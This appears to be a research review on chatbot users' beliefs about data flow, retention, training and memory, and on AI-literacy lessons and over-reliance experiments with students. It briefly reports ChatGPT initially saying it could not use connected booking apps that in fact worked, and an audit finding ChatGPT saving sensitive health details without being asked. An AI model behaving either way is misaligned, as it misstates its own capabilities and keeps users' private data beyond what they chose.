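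The staged ending may have widened the gap. The confirmation on the screenshot came from Gemini, and the interviewer, following a script, told participants that Gemini succeeded in booking a hotel most of the time. The researchers had checked and found that the confirmation hadn't triggered a booking request, so participants were explaining the route of a transaction that never took place. The researchers also had no record of where the data actually went to mark the drawings against, so the study describes people's beliefs but doesn't measure objective literacy.

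The interviewer also mentioned Expedia as an example of a ChatGPT plugin before anyone drew anything, but the script doesn't introduce Google Hotels in a similar way. This may partly explain why all 21 people put Expedia in the same place.

Interviews with 21 people are a good way to discover what kinds of beliefs exist, and the difference between the two chatbots was consistent within this group, but the sample is too small to estimate reliably how common each belief is. Even if the 21 had been a random sample of American chatbot users, the share of all such users with no concerns about ChatGPT could plausibly have been anywhere from 53% to 92%.

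*Designing Privacy Choice in Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* reports a larger study with more mixed results. In two surveys, a total of 486 people responded to short scenarios, and researchers interviewed 16 more people. Participants sometimes trusted third-party arrangements more when a chatbot personalised its service. But when data went to outside companies, they felt they had more control in first-party arrangements. A general preference for third-party services wouldn't explain both results.

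### The same booking in 2026

Both bookings would look different today. OpenAI stopped new conversations with plugins on 19 March 2024 and let people continue old ones only until 9 April (OpenAI community forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*). In October 2025 it introduced apps inside ChatGPT. Expedia and Booking.com were among the first, and *What will OpenAI's third-party app integration mean for users?* (Cabral, 2025) lists the others. When someone first connects an app, ChatGPT shows a prompt meant to explain what data the developer may receive (OpenAI, *Introducing apps in ChatGPT*). These data can include relevant parts of the conversation and the user's approximate location (OpenAI, *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*).

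A visible app doesn't always make it clear who is doing the work. For *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* (2026), journalists at the travel news site Skift connected Booking.com, Expedia and the tour seller Viator to ChatGPT and tested them. ChatGPT initially responded that it couldn't use them, but each worked after further prompting.

Google has changed more, and in August 2026 it began letting people in the United States book hotels with ten partners inside AI Mode, its conversational search service (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout*). The travel-industry publication PhocusWire reports that the partners include Expedia and Booking.com. Users choose "Continue on Google" and pay with Google Pay, while the hotel or booking site remains the official seller and handles customer service (Google, *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search*).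 Someone can now make an Expedia booking without leaving Google, which is hard to describe as either first-party or third-party.

This would be a useful follow-up to the original study. Expedia's presence should reassure people who worried about Gemini because they couldn't see a familiar booking company, but it shouldn't help much if they worried because of Google's name. The different endings would still be a problem, though. *Hotels are moving into ChatGPT, but not the payment* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Radisson and Motel 6 launched hotel services in ChatGPT in July 2026, both sent customers to their own websites to pay. People might also have a new reason to be wary of Gemini, because it carries a prominent warning not to enter confidential information. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, from the privacy association IAPP, found no such warning in the other assistants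 it examined.

### An experiment on data flow and trust

To show that beliefs about data flow cause trust, researchers would need to change those beliefs while keeping the brand, the information requested and how the booking ends the same.

Written scenarios are an inexpensive way to start. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 300 people each judged how appropriate and how concerning they found 30 short descriptions of how someone might use chatbot data. The researchers varied features such as consent, location and whether the data identified the user to estimate the effect of each. A hotel version could vary who owns the booking service, how well known it is and which companies receive the card number. But because a scenario tells people where the data go, their answers would show how they react to that information, not where they believe the data go when they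 have only a screen to judge by.

A stronger experiment would use two versions of a working chatbot from an invented company, with identical screens. One would send users' contact details straight to the booking site, and the other would also keep a copy. Half the users, chosen at random, would see an accurate diagram of their version's data flow, and the rest an equally polished diagram about something irrelevant, such as how hotel prices change. The researchers would separately randomise whether the booking site had a famous or unfamiliar name. Afterwards they would test whether people knew who held their details, ask how much they trusted the service, and see whether they were willing to enter their real phone number.

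If beliefs about data flow matter, people who see the accurate diagram should be less willing to share their number with the version that keeps a copy than with the one that doesn't. If the diagram makes them more willing in both cases, they are probably responding to an appearance of openness. If only the famous name makes a difference, Wang and colleagues' participants were probably reacting more to Expedia's reputation than to seeing where their data went. In every case, researchers would need the knowledge test to check that the diagram had taught people anything.

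Such an experiment would need far more than 21 people. If 60% of users would normally share their number and a change in the service reduced this to 45%, researchers would need about 340 people, in two equal groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. They would need about four times as many to detect a 15-point difference between the diagram's effects in the two versions.

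## What users believe about storage and training, and what ChatGPT remembers

What people think a company does with their conversations can affect what they are willing to type. For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024), Zhang, Yao and colleagues interviewed 19 chatbot users about this in July and August 2023. ChatGPT had no memory feature then, and OpenAI has since changed some of its settings, so a few beliefs that were wrong at the time are now closer to the truth and at least one correct belief is out of date.

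### Nineteen users in 2023

Eighteen participants used ChatGPT and one used Bing Chat, most of them at least once a week. Nine had a technical background. The recruitment material didn't mention privacy, to avoid attracting people who already worried about it. Each person brought at least three of their own conversations and talked through what they had shared. They then drew how they thought the chatbot produces an answer and how the company uses their messages to improve it.

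Four people pictured something like magic, in which a message goes in and an answer comes out. Eight thought the chatbot searches the internet or a database for keywords and combines what it finds. Six, all with technical backgrounds, knew that a trained model generates the answer word by word. As for how the chatbot improves, eight people thought the company uses messages only to judge whether an answer was good, while ten thought messages become training data. Two of those ten believed they were training a personal version that nobody else would use.

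Understanding how a chatbot writes didn't guarantee that people knew what happens to their chats. Five of the six who understood word-by-word generation thought of their messages as training data, but so did five of the 12 who pictured the process as magic or a search. A literacy test that only covers how models generate text could miss much of what people believe about their data.

These beliefs matter because a model can memorise passages from its training data and reproduce them for someone else. Only three participants brought up this risk before the interviewers did. Because of it, one of them hesitated to ask ChatGPT to review her short stories, and another pasted in his unpublished paper a few sentences at a time. A woman who thought that messages only help to rate answers couldn't see how a zip code in her prompt might appear in a later answer.

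When deciding what to disclose, all 19 people also considered whether the chatbot seemed able to help, and nine felt that so much of their information was already available elsewhere that sharing more made little difference. The Bing user described his memories of his dead brother because the chatbot kept asking ("He wanted to know everything"). Fifteen people sometimes removed or changed details, or asked only for general advice. One of the other four knew that his chats could resurface in someone else's answers and that he could opt out of training, but he hesitated because opting out would also have switched off his chat history.

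Fourteen of the 18 ChatGPT users had never heard of the opt-out, and the four who knew about it all had technical backgrounds. Users could opt out and keep their history by filling in a separate form, but OpenAI had put the link in a help article, and no participant found it unaided.

Zhang and colleagues also read 200 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared through a browser extension, and 106 contained personal information. They had deliberately picked more conversations in which software detected such information, so the proportion isn't typical. Some of the information belonged to other people. One user pasted in an email exchange about poor living conditions, and it included the name, address and phone number of the staff member handling the complaint.

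### What the companies keep and what they train on

OpenAI has since separated training from chat history. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, updated on 4 November 2026, people with Free, Plus and Pro accounts still share their chats for training by default, but they can turn this off and keep their history. Under a privacy policy change that took effect on 8 October 2025, Anthropic can train on consumers' chats if they agree.

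OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* fill in the rest of the rules for personal accounts:

| | ChatGPT (November 2026) | Gemini (May 2026) | Claude (June and July 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Saved chats** | Stay until the user deletes them | Disappear after 18 months unless the user changes the setting | Stay for as long as "reasonably necessary" or until the user deletes them |
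| **After deletion** | OpenAI removes them within 30 days, except for security or legal reasons or if it has already separated them from the account | Google keeps any that human reviewers have seen for up to three years | Anthropic removes them from storage within 30 days, except for legal reasons or rule violations |
| **Training** | On by default for Free, Plus and Pro | Yes, while a setting called Keep Activity is on | Yes, if the user allows it or the company's systems flag the chat for safety review |
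| **Chats exempt from training** | Temporary chats | Temporary chats | Incognito chats |

If a Claude user allows training, Anthropic may also keep de-identified copies for up to five years.

Rating an answer can override these choices. When someone who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down in ChatGPT, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Google collects the last 24 hours of a user's chats along with any feedback, and Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years.

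ChatGPT's memory carries details from one chat into another and has its own settings. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, updated around 21 October 2026, lists past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. If someone mentions an illness while asking about travel insurance and then turns off training, ChatGPT can still remember the illness. Turning off memory leaves the chat in their history, and deleting the chat may leave a separate saved memory. To remove the detail, they have to delete both the chat and the saved memory, along with any copy in a file or connected app. In Gemini, deleting a chat is enough to stop it from personalising later answers, although Google may still hold a copy that a reviewer has seen.

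### An audit of ChatGPT's saved memories

In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) compared what people typed into ChatGPT with what it saved. In February 2026, 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated their full chat histories, which contained 179,057 conversations. Zaman and Hoque used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to label the health information in each conversation. They checked 200 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 94%.

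About 21% of the conversations contained personal health information. The histories also included 7,051 saved memories, belonging to 766 of the users. To check whether users had asked for these, the researchers searched the message before each memory for phrases such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings. They found such a request in only 4.64% of cases. The search could miss indirect requests, such as "from now on, keep your answers short". But even if it missed four out of five requests, users would have asked for fewer than a quarter of the memories.

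The share of memories about health is less certain. The model labelled 41% of the memories as health disclosures but gave 82% of them the lowest risk score, which is meant for text with no personal health data. These results conflict, because at least 1,608 of the 2,899 "health" memories must have received that lowest score. The labels seem less reliable than the scores, because most of these memories fell into a category for age, gender and occupation. One example describes a 74-year-old grandfather who looks after a toddler in a house with steep stairs, and mentions no illness. If the scores are right, at most 18% of the memories contained health information.

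A smaller group of 515 memories (7%) is more clearly sensitive. The model labelled these as containing symptoms, stigmatised conditions such as HIV or addiction, the names of hospitals or doctors, or identifiers such as patient numbers. The audit doesn't report how many of these memories users had asked ChatGPT to save. But the researchers found only about 327 requests to save memories of any kind, so even if all of them were for this group, ChatGPT would have saved at least about 188 without being asked.

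On an undated help page, OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. The audit suggests that this training often fails. Zaman and Hoque complain more broadly that OpenAI presented memory as something users control while ChatGPT saved most details automatically. This complaint is less convincing because OpenAI warned on its help page that ChatGPT might save details without being asked, as a screenshot in their own appendix shows.

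Their figures also don't support their claim that memory disproportionately keeps the riskiest medical details. Symptoms were the main disclosure in 16% of the health conversations and 4% of the health memories, while stigmatised conditions were the main disclosure in 8% and 5%. High-risk material made up 3.6% of both conversations and memories.

Most health conversations left no saved memory. Each memory came from a different conversation, so even using the generous 41% figure, at most about 8% of the health conversations could have produced a health memory. However, some of the conversations may predate the saved-memory feature. The audit also couldn't detect when ChatGPT drew on past chats directly, without a saved memory. ChatGPT has been able to do this since April 2025, according to OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming*.

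The same post introduced a system that gathers details from many chats in the background without being asked. Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026 users saw a summary by default instead of individual entries, and that exported histories no longer seemed to include those entries. Users can switch back to the older list, but outsiders would struggle to repeat the audit.

### Too much trust and too little

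Someone who believes that companies use messages only to rate answers will probably trust those companies too much with private information, since all three train on at least some chats. One of the 2023 participants believed that the programming assistant GitHub Copilot worked offline and was therefore safer than ChatGPT, but it ran on remote servers. Another assumed that ChatGPT would separate her identity from anything it memorised. Companies sometimes unlink chats from accounts, as Google does before sending them to outside reviewers, but this alone doesn't remove a name typed into the chat.

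Four participants trusted OpenAI more because they didn't think it would sell their data or use it for marketing. Their belief about marketing is out of date. OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026, and its *Ads in ChatGPT*, updated in October, explains that past chats and memories can influence which advertisements people on the Free and Go plans see if personalisation is on. OpenAI also states that it never sells users' data to advertisers or shows them anyone's chats. Google likewise denies selling personal information, and in May 2026 it was not using Gemini chats for advertising. If these statements are true, the two participants who worried that companies might sell their data were too distrustful about that, though not about marketing.

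Users' fear that others will see their chats is partly justified, because models can reproduce memorised text. One woman thought that ChatGPT adds users' conversations to a knowledge base it searches for answers. This belief could easily have led to unwarranted distrust. But she was among the participants who remained unconcerned, mostly because they thought they had shared nothing sensitive, so correcting her belief might not have changed her behaviour.

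Two people suspected that companies don't fully delete data. Their suspicion later gained support when a court order led OpenAI to preserve deleted and temporary chats from mid-May 2025. VentureBeat quoted social media posts from users who were astonished to learn this, so some people had evidently believed that deletion was complete, though a few posts aren't enough to tell how many.

Zaman and Hoque write that most users assume a disclosure stays within one chat, citing Zhang and colleagues. But Zhang and colleagues' paper doesn't report that belief, and its interviews took place months before ChatGPT's memory feature arrived in April 2024. The two participants who thought they were training a personal version believed something closer to the opposite. One didn't want to share her account in case another person's messages made her version worse. She was wrong about training, but with memory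 switched on, someone else's chats on her account could now affect the answers she gets.

### Correcting the beliefs

In the 2023 interviews, after the drawing exercise, the interviewers explained how the chatbot handles data, including the risk of memorisation. Of the 16 people who hadn't already raised that risk, four became more worried about what they disclosed, and three of those four said they might share less in future. Most of the others stayed unconcerned.

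With so few participants, the proportion of similar users who would become more worried could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 52%. There was no comparison group, and participants may have told the interviewers what they seemed to want to hear. The explanation may have improved their knowledge, but nobody measured their trust before and after it or checked what they typed later, so these interviews can't show whether it changed their trust or their decisions.

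More people seem to have been interested in opting out of training than in the risk. Many wanted to opt out even though they weren't worried, and one woman said she would like the "peace of mind". Several others liked the idea but didn't want to lose their chat history. OpenAI now lets users opt out without losing it, so the same explanation might persuade more people to change the setting today. It might also increase their trust in ChatGPT, because turning off training would give them a good reason to feel safer.

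A randomised experiment could test this by explaining the settings to half the participants and then comparing what each group shares in ordinary and temporary chats. A general drop in disclosure wouldn't necessarily be an improvement. One of the 2023 participants wanted financial advice but didn't feel comfortable mentioning his income or his children, and he gave up when the answers were too general to help. He might have chosen differently if he had known about a temporary chat. Today, temporary chats stay out of ChatGPT's memory and training, though OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days.

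## A short lesson on ChatGPT for Estonian students

Two early experiments suggested that a few minutes of reading can help people handle AI advice better. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied machine-learning models applied to data unlike their training data, as when a model trained on house prices in one city has to value houses in another. A short text warning people that AI performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. Morrill and Noetel (2023) gave university students a five-minute text on AI literacy, which reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Their result is more encouraging, because a text that only made people suspicious would have increased under-reliance.

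Other early evidence was less hopeful. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) found that people trusted wrong recommendations from machine-learning systems even when they knew a lot about machine learning. The researchers suggested that skill in maths and logic might matter as much as this knowledge.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a similar lesson using answers from ChatGPT. They cite both of the encouraging results, but point out that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems and mostly recruited university students. Puppart (2025), in *Gümnaasiumiõpilaste liigne tuginemine ChatGPT valedele soovitustele*, an Estonian-language paper on the same experiment, adds that people have to form an opinion of a simulated system while using it, whereas they presumably already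 have one of ChatGPT. Puppart and Aru gave their lesson to a randomly chosen group and compared its decisions with those of a control group, whereas the interviewers in 2023 explained data handling to everyone.

### The lesson and the puzzles

In October 2024, 42 final-year students from ten Estonian schools completed the experiment online. The researchers left out six who had rushed. The other 36 were all aged 18 or 19. Nineteen of them had received the lesson and 17 had not. The researchers told students that the study was about motivation so that they wouldn't be looking for wrong answers.

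Everyone read a short introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths, such as translating and summarising. The control group read only this, which took 0.9 minutes on average. The taught group spent 4.3 minutes in all, also reading about how ChatGPT predicts the next word, how to write a clear prompt and what kinds of mistakes to expect. In one screenshot, ChatGPT wrongly named the statesman Jaan Tõnisson, instead of Martin Klein, as Estonia's first Olympic silver medallist. The lesson ended with tips, including asking the same question several times and checking facts elsewhere.

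The students then worked on eight puzzles for grades 7 and 8 from the Kangaroo mathematics competition. A screenshot below each puzzle showed a real answer from GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Puppart and Aru had tried out a number of puzzles and picked four that GPT-4o got right and four that it got wrong, so the 50% error rate does not measure GPT-4o's general accuracy on such puzzles.

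The researchers wanted wrong answers that looked plausible at first but contained a mistake a careful reader could find. In a puzzle about a faulty scale, for example, ChatGPT's working gave one object a weight of −200 grams, but 19 of the 36 students accepted the answer. In a puzzle about two inaccurate clocks, ChatGPT confused "fast" with "slow" in its first step, and 18 students accepted that answer.

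For each puzzle, students said whether they would use ChatGPT's answer. Those who said yes moved on, and those who said no chose from four other answers. Puppart and Aru left ChatGPT's answer off this list so that students would have to think about it, instead of clicking "no" every time and solving the puzzle themselves. This meant that when ChatGPT was right, all four options were wrong. In a puzzle about choosing two training days a week, anyone who rejected the correct answer of 14 had to pick 16, 12, 10 or 8.

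A "no" is hard to interpret because the researchers asked students whether they would use the answer, not whether they thought it was right. A student who wanted to do the puzzle herself would count as under-relying, even if she had no doubts about ChatGPT. The lesson may have encouraged students to do the puzzles themselves, since it ended by reminding them that ChatGPT is "a tool, not a replacement for thinking".

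### What the students felt they had learned

After reading, students rated on a four-point scale how much better informed they felt. The taught group gave significantly higher ratings than the control group for how ChatGPT works (3.37 against 2.77) and how to use it wisely (3.42 against 2.77). For ChatGPT's limits and risks, the ratings were 2.95 and 2.77, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is odd, since much of the lesson was about limits, but Puppart and Aru suggest that the students may already have known about them.

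These self-ratings aren't very reliable. More than half of the control group agreed that they were better informed about ChatGPT's limits, although the text they read didn't mention any. Some students probably agreed out of politeness, or because they assumed a text about ChatGPT must have taught them something. When Puppart averaged the three ratings for each student, the difference between the groups narrowly missed significance (p = .053).

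The students didn't take a knowledge test, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the lesson improved their objective literacy. The researchers also didn't ask about trust in ChatGPT. The nearest measure was students' confidence in their own answers, which was about the same in both groups. The experiment provides much better evidence about students' decisions.

### More right answers rejected

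Students who had taken the lesson accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1% in the control group. That difference was significant (p = .025), meaning that a gap at least this large would occur in about one in 40 such experiments if the lesson had no effect. The difference was also fairly large, at 0.78 standard deviations (d).

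The table shows the same results as acceptance rates, with the number of decisions behind each:

| | Control group (17 students) | Taught group (19 students) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers accepted | 55 of 68 (80.9%) | 48 of 76 (63.2%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 38 of 68 (55.9%) | 37 of 76 (48.7%) |
| Discernment | 25 points | 14 points |
| Good decisions (right accepted or wrong rejected) | 63% | 57% |
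| d′ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| c | −0.51 | −0.15 |

For the control group, z(0.809) is 0.874 and z(0.559) is 0.148, which gives:

d′ = 0.874 − 0.148 ≈ 0.73

c = −½ × (0.874 + 0.148) ≈ −0.51

For the taught group, z(0.632) is 0.336 and z(0.487) is −0.033:

d′ = 0.336 − (−0.033) ≈ 0.37

c = −½ × (0.336 − 0.033) ≈ −0.15

The control group was lenient, accepting more answers than it rejected. The taught group was stricter, with a threshold closer to neutral. Its students were also apparently worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as d′, the measure of this ability, fell by half.

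The data don't require the strange conclusion that four minutes of reading about ChatGPT's mistakes made students worse at noticing them. If the lesson had changed only the threshold, moving c to −0.15 and leaving d′ at 0.73, the taught group would have accepted about 53 of its 76 right answers and 32 of its 76 wrong ones. It actually accepted 48 right answers and 37 wrong ones. These differences of five decisions each, spread over 19 students, could easily be chance.

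The simplest reading is that the lesson made students more cautious about everything, much like the invented lecture on chatbot failures. But Puppart and Aru didn't calculate d′ or c, and these figures are only an illustration. They are calculated as if each group were one person, which tends to understate d′ when people have different thresholds. The fall in discernment is also very uncertain. If the share of right answers a student accepts is unrelated to the share of wrong ones, the published spread of scores is compatible with anything from a fall of about 36 points to a rise of about 15. The range would be narrower if, as seems likely, some students accept more answers of both kinds.

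Caution also lowered students' scores on average, even though half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong. The researchers had asked students to get as many puzzles right as they could. A student who accepted all eight of ChatGPT's answers would have scored 4, while the average student scored about 3.5. When students rejected a wrong answer, they then found the right one only 22 times out of 69, compared with about 17 expected from guessing. The lower scores are also partly due to the experiment removing ChatGPT's answer from the list after a student rejected it, so that rejecting a right answer always lost the point. Outside an experiment, someone who doubts a right answer can check it and still use it.

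### Why the lesson might have had this effect

Seeing ChatGPT's mistakes may have put students off its answers in general, as psychologists have found with other algorithms. Puppart and Aru think this explanation fits their data badly, because a general aversion should have reduced over-reliance as well as acceptance of right answers. But over-reliance did fall, by 7 points, and because the groups were small, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13. A general aversion remains quite possible, since that interval includes a fall of 18 points, the same as the drop in acceptance of right answers.

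Puppart's own paper is more open to this explanation. It suggests that the lesson led students towards a rule of thumb such as "if you don't know, don't trust", and that this affected how they responded to ChatGPT's answers, both right and wrong.

Such a rule is understandable given what the lesson taught. It warned that ChatGPT can fail at even simple maths and logic problems, and the students then faced eight maths and logic problems. It also warned that ChatGPT makes mistakes unpredictably and sounds confident when it does. These warnings are true, but they are a reason to doubt all eight answers equally. Chiang and Yin's warning was more selective, because people could judge whether each case looked unfamiliar and doubt only those that did.

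The students also couldn't use most of the practical advice, such as rephrasing the question or asking ChatGPT to explain a step, because they had only screenshots. They could read the working and look for errors, but the lesson gave them no practice in doing so. Puppart similarly points out that someone who writes better prompts may get fewer wrong answers, and that an experiment with ready-made answers can't detect this benefit.

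Puppart and Aru offer two explanations for why over-reliance didn't fall significantly. One is that the lesson didn't teach students enough, especially about ChatGPT's limits. They doubt this because students felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it. But the study didn't test students' knowledge, so the explanation remains possible.

Puppart and Aru's other explanation is that knowing more about AI doesn't directly change how carefully people think. Students in the taught group spent about a minute and a half on each puzzle, no longer than the control group. To support this explanation, Puppart and Aru cite research on people using ChatGPT for reasoning tasks. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a later account of that research from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, reports that users in general overestimated how well they had done.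 Those who considered themselves more AI literate were especially likely to be overconfident.

Puppart and Aru link over-reliance to fast thinking because students who spent longer on the puzzles where ChatGPT's answer was wrong accepted fewer of those answers (a correlation of −0.41). But students who spent longer on the puzzles where its answer was right also rejected more of those answers (0.35), so telling students to slow down might produce the same trade-off as the lesson. Puppart suggests that the puzzles with right answers may have been so easy that the more able students decided quickly. If so, the second correlation would reflect ability more than any effect of taking time.

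### How much 36 students can show

The sample is very small. With a two-sided test, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance only if the true fall was at least about 28 points, or half of the control group's rate. For the same chance of detecting a true fall of 7 points, which is what Puppart and Aru observed, they would have needed more than 500 students. They conclude that even a larger study would probably not find a large effect, but their data can't rule one out. The experiment could easily have missed a useful reduction, so it doesn't show that the lesson failed to reduce over-reliance.

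Puppart and Aru report a p value of .236 for over-reliance, but their other figures imply that it comes from a one-sided test, which can only detect a difference in the predicted direction. The two-sided value would be about .47. A one-sided test is defensible because Puppart had predicted a fall in over-reliance. Neither value is close to significant, but the p value for under-reliance is two-sided, so the two reported values aren't directly comparable.

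A more serious problem is that the researchers excluded students who spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson but didn't apply the same rule to the control text. This rule accounted for five of the six exclusions, and the control group probably still included students who had skimmed. Students who skim may also accept ChatGPT's answers without much thought, so excluding them from only the taught group could make the lesson seem to increase caution more than it did. If those five had rejected right answers at the same rate as the control group, under-reliance among everyone assigned to the lesson would have been about 33%, and the p value would have been about .06.

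The evidence for the increase in under-reliance also comes from only four puzzles. Across both groups, students rejected right answers 41 times, and 31 of those rejections came from two puzzles, the one about training days and one about a lion hidden in one of three rooms. Puppart and Aru don't break these rejections down by group, so the lesson may have made students more suspicious of only a particular kind of answer.

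The wrong answers seem to have been convincing, at least in a small pilot. Seven people with secondary education tried the puzzles beforehand, and whenever they accepted a wrong answer, they agreed that it was correct. But they accepted only 25% of the wrong answers, less than half the rate in the main experiment. With so few people, it's hard to tell whether the students were less careful or the difference was mostly chance.

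GPT-4o is now an old model, and a lesson in 2026 that warned students about simple logic problems would be out of date. General caution would also do more harm with a more accurate chatbot. If the chatbot were right 95% of the time, the same change in acceptance rates would lead students to reject about 168 more right answers and only about four more wrong ones out of every 1,000 answers. Students might become less suspicious, though, as they noticed how often the chatbot was right.

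Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), on a workshop in French schools, cites the experiment but tests a different kind of teaching. A replication would need several hundred students, a real knowledge test and the same exclusion rules for both groups. Researchers should also ask students whether they think each answer is right before asking whether they want to use it, to separate distrust from a wish to solve the puzzle alone.

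Before seeing the results, Puppart sensibly defined success as reducing over-reliance without increasing under-reliance. Puppart and Aru recommend that future lessons also describe ChatGPT's strengths, including the kinds of task on which it is reliable and far better than people. This could help students decide when to use a chatbot. It would help less with a set of eight similar puzzles where half of ChatGPT's answers are wrong, because knowing how good ChatGPT is at puzzles in general doesn't reveal which answers contain a mistake.

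Haritz and colleagues go further, arguing that schools should explicitly aim for calibrated trust. In their example, pupils sort animal cards by hand, draw the rules as a decision tree and then write them as a program, explaining at each stage how the system reaches its result. This is much more active than reading a text for four minutes, but they propose it as a framework and don't report a trial of whether it improves decisions. A decision tree is far easier to follow than a language model. Pupils who can explain why their tree classified a bat as a bird would still need practice with chatbot answers to notice that ChatGPT had set a clock ten minutes wrong.

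## A school workshop and unguided testing of a chatbot

The Estonian students read about ChatGPT and then judged screenshots. A research group based mainly in Bordeaux has had more encouraging results with a two-hour workshop in which pupils practise on a real chatbot. But in an American study, experimenting with a chatbot on their own made people trust it more, even if they had found something wrong with it.

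### Pupils without a lesson

The workshop grew out of an earlier study of pupils who had no lesson. In that study, *The Illusion of Understanding* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025), 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 worked through six science problems with ChatGPT 3.5, an early version. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Some prompts were good, and others were weak because they left out the goal and the context. For a problem about why lakes freeze from the top down, a weak prompt might be "Tell me about ice" (an invented example). Pupils judged the prompt, then either sent it or wrote their own. They rated each reply and finally explained the science in their own words.

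The pupils could barely tell good prompts from weak ones. Their average d′ was 0.19, which could easily be due to chance. They also went ahead with 76% of the prompts they had judged to be weak. This was less careless than it looks, because writing a new prompt seldom helped much. The researchers rated ChatGPT's reply as clear and in-depth 84% of the time after a good suggested prompt, 39% after a prompt the pupil had written, and 31% after a weak suggested prompt.

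Pupils rated 75.9% of the in-depth replies as useful, and 71.4% of the shallow ones. These figures probably exaggerate how badly they judged. Abdelghani and colleagues counted the middle rating on a three-point scale as favourable, but that rating was for replies that gave general or incomplete information, so a pupil who chose it for a shallow reply had described the reply correctly. The researchers were also grading depth, so a pupil who accepted a shallow reply wasn't necessarily accepting a wrong one.

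The lack of follow-up is harder to excuse. Only 14 of the 63 pupils asked ChatGPT any further questions, and they asked 22 in total. On average, pupils explained only about half of the problems well.

### What the workshop taught

For *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues tested a workshop with 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at one French school. Seventy-six took the workshop and 40 did not. It began with how language models generate text and why their answers can be wrong or incomplete even when they are fluent. The class then discussed common problems in chatbot answers. Finally, small groups received a goal and a first prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer, and revised the prompt or continued the conversation if needed.

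Two days later, these pupils had 90 minutes to work on six science problems like those in the earlier study. The control group did the same problems without having attended the workshop. Three of each pupil's suggested prompts were good and three were weak, but nobody told the pupils this. Most pupils used GPT-4o mini, a small model that was old by 2026.

| | No workshop | Workshop | Size of the difference |
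| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected weak prompts | 33.3% | 48.5% | Odds ratio for accepting: 0.47 (p = .022) |
| Rejected good prompts | 20.8% | 25.6% | Not significant (p = .385) |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a weak prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% | d = 0.80 (p < .001) |
| Average final score out of 20 | 10.29 | 11.38 | Rank-biserial correlation: 0.23 (p = .040) |

The odds ratio means workshop pupils had about half the odds of accepting a weak prompt, after adjusting for how confident they felt about the problem. The largest effect was on follow-up questions, which workshop pupils asked about twice as often.

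The gain in final scores was small. If we picked one pupil at random from each group, the workshop pupil would have the higher score about 61% of the time, counting ties as half. Clerc and colleagues used a rank-based test because the workshop group's scores weren't normally distributed. An ordinary comparison of the two averages gives a p value of about .10, so the result depends somewhat on the choice of test. GPT-4o marked the answers. The researchers had first checked on a sample that it agreed with human markers about as well as the human markers agreed with one another.

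Pupils in the control group scored 4.3 points lower on problems where they had replaced a good prompt than on problems where they had kept one. Pupils in the workshop group scored 1.6 points higher when they had replaced one. This suggests that the workshop pupils had learned to write better replacements, which would matter more in everyday use than turning down a suggestion. But the comparison includes only pupils who kept some good prompts and replaced others, and pupils in the control group seldom replaced them.

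### Better judgement or more doubt?

With the workshop, pupils rejected 15 percentage points more of the weak prompts and 5 points more of the good ones. If the workshop had only made pupils suspicious, they should also have rejected more of both kinds. The pattern is better than in the Estonian experiment, where the lesson mostly increased rejection of right answers, but the difference between the 15-point and 5-point increases could be due to chance (p = .228). Pupils' average d′ for prompts was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, a difference that could also be due to chance (p = .150).

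The workshop pupils also seem to have become stricter. Treating each group as one person, as for the Estonian data, gives these figures:

| | No workshop | Workshop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| d′ | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| c | −0.62 | −0.35 |
| β | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Clerc and colleagues report no difference in response bias, but they measured it with β, which combines the threshold with sensitivity:

β = e^(d′ × c)

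The workshop group's higher d′ almost exactly offsets its stricter threshold, so β stays nearly the same even though c has moved. The result therefore doesn't rule out a general increase in caution.

Clerc and colleagues also report that pupils judged the correctness of answers more accurately after good prompts than after weak ones (odds ratio 2.06), and that the workshop increased this difference (by a factor of 2.52, p = .012). But their statistical model predicts whether a pupil called the answer correct, not whether the pupil was right. If the 2.06 refers to the control group, as it usually would in such a model, the odds ratio for the workshop group is about 5.2. With these ratios, if half the pupils in each group called an answer correct after a weak prompt, about 67% of the control group and 84% of the workshop group would do so after a good one.

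That difference is sizeable and in the direction one would hope for, but the researchers gave no separate figures for answers that were actually correct and those that were wrong. To protect pupils' privacy, they didn't collect the conversations, so they couldn't mark the answers each pupil saw. They had checked only that weak prompts tended to produce poor answers and good prompts better ones. But a weak prompt can still produce a true but general answer, and a good prompt can produce a false one.

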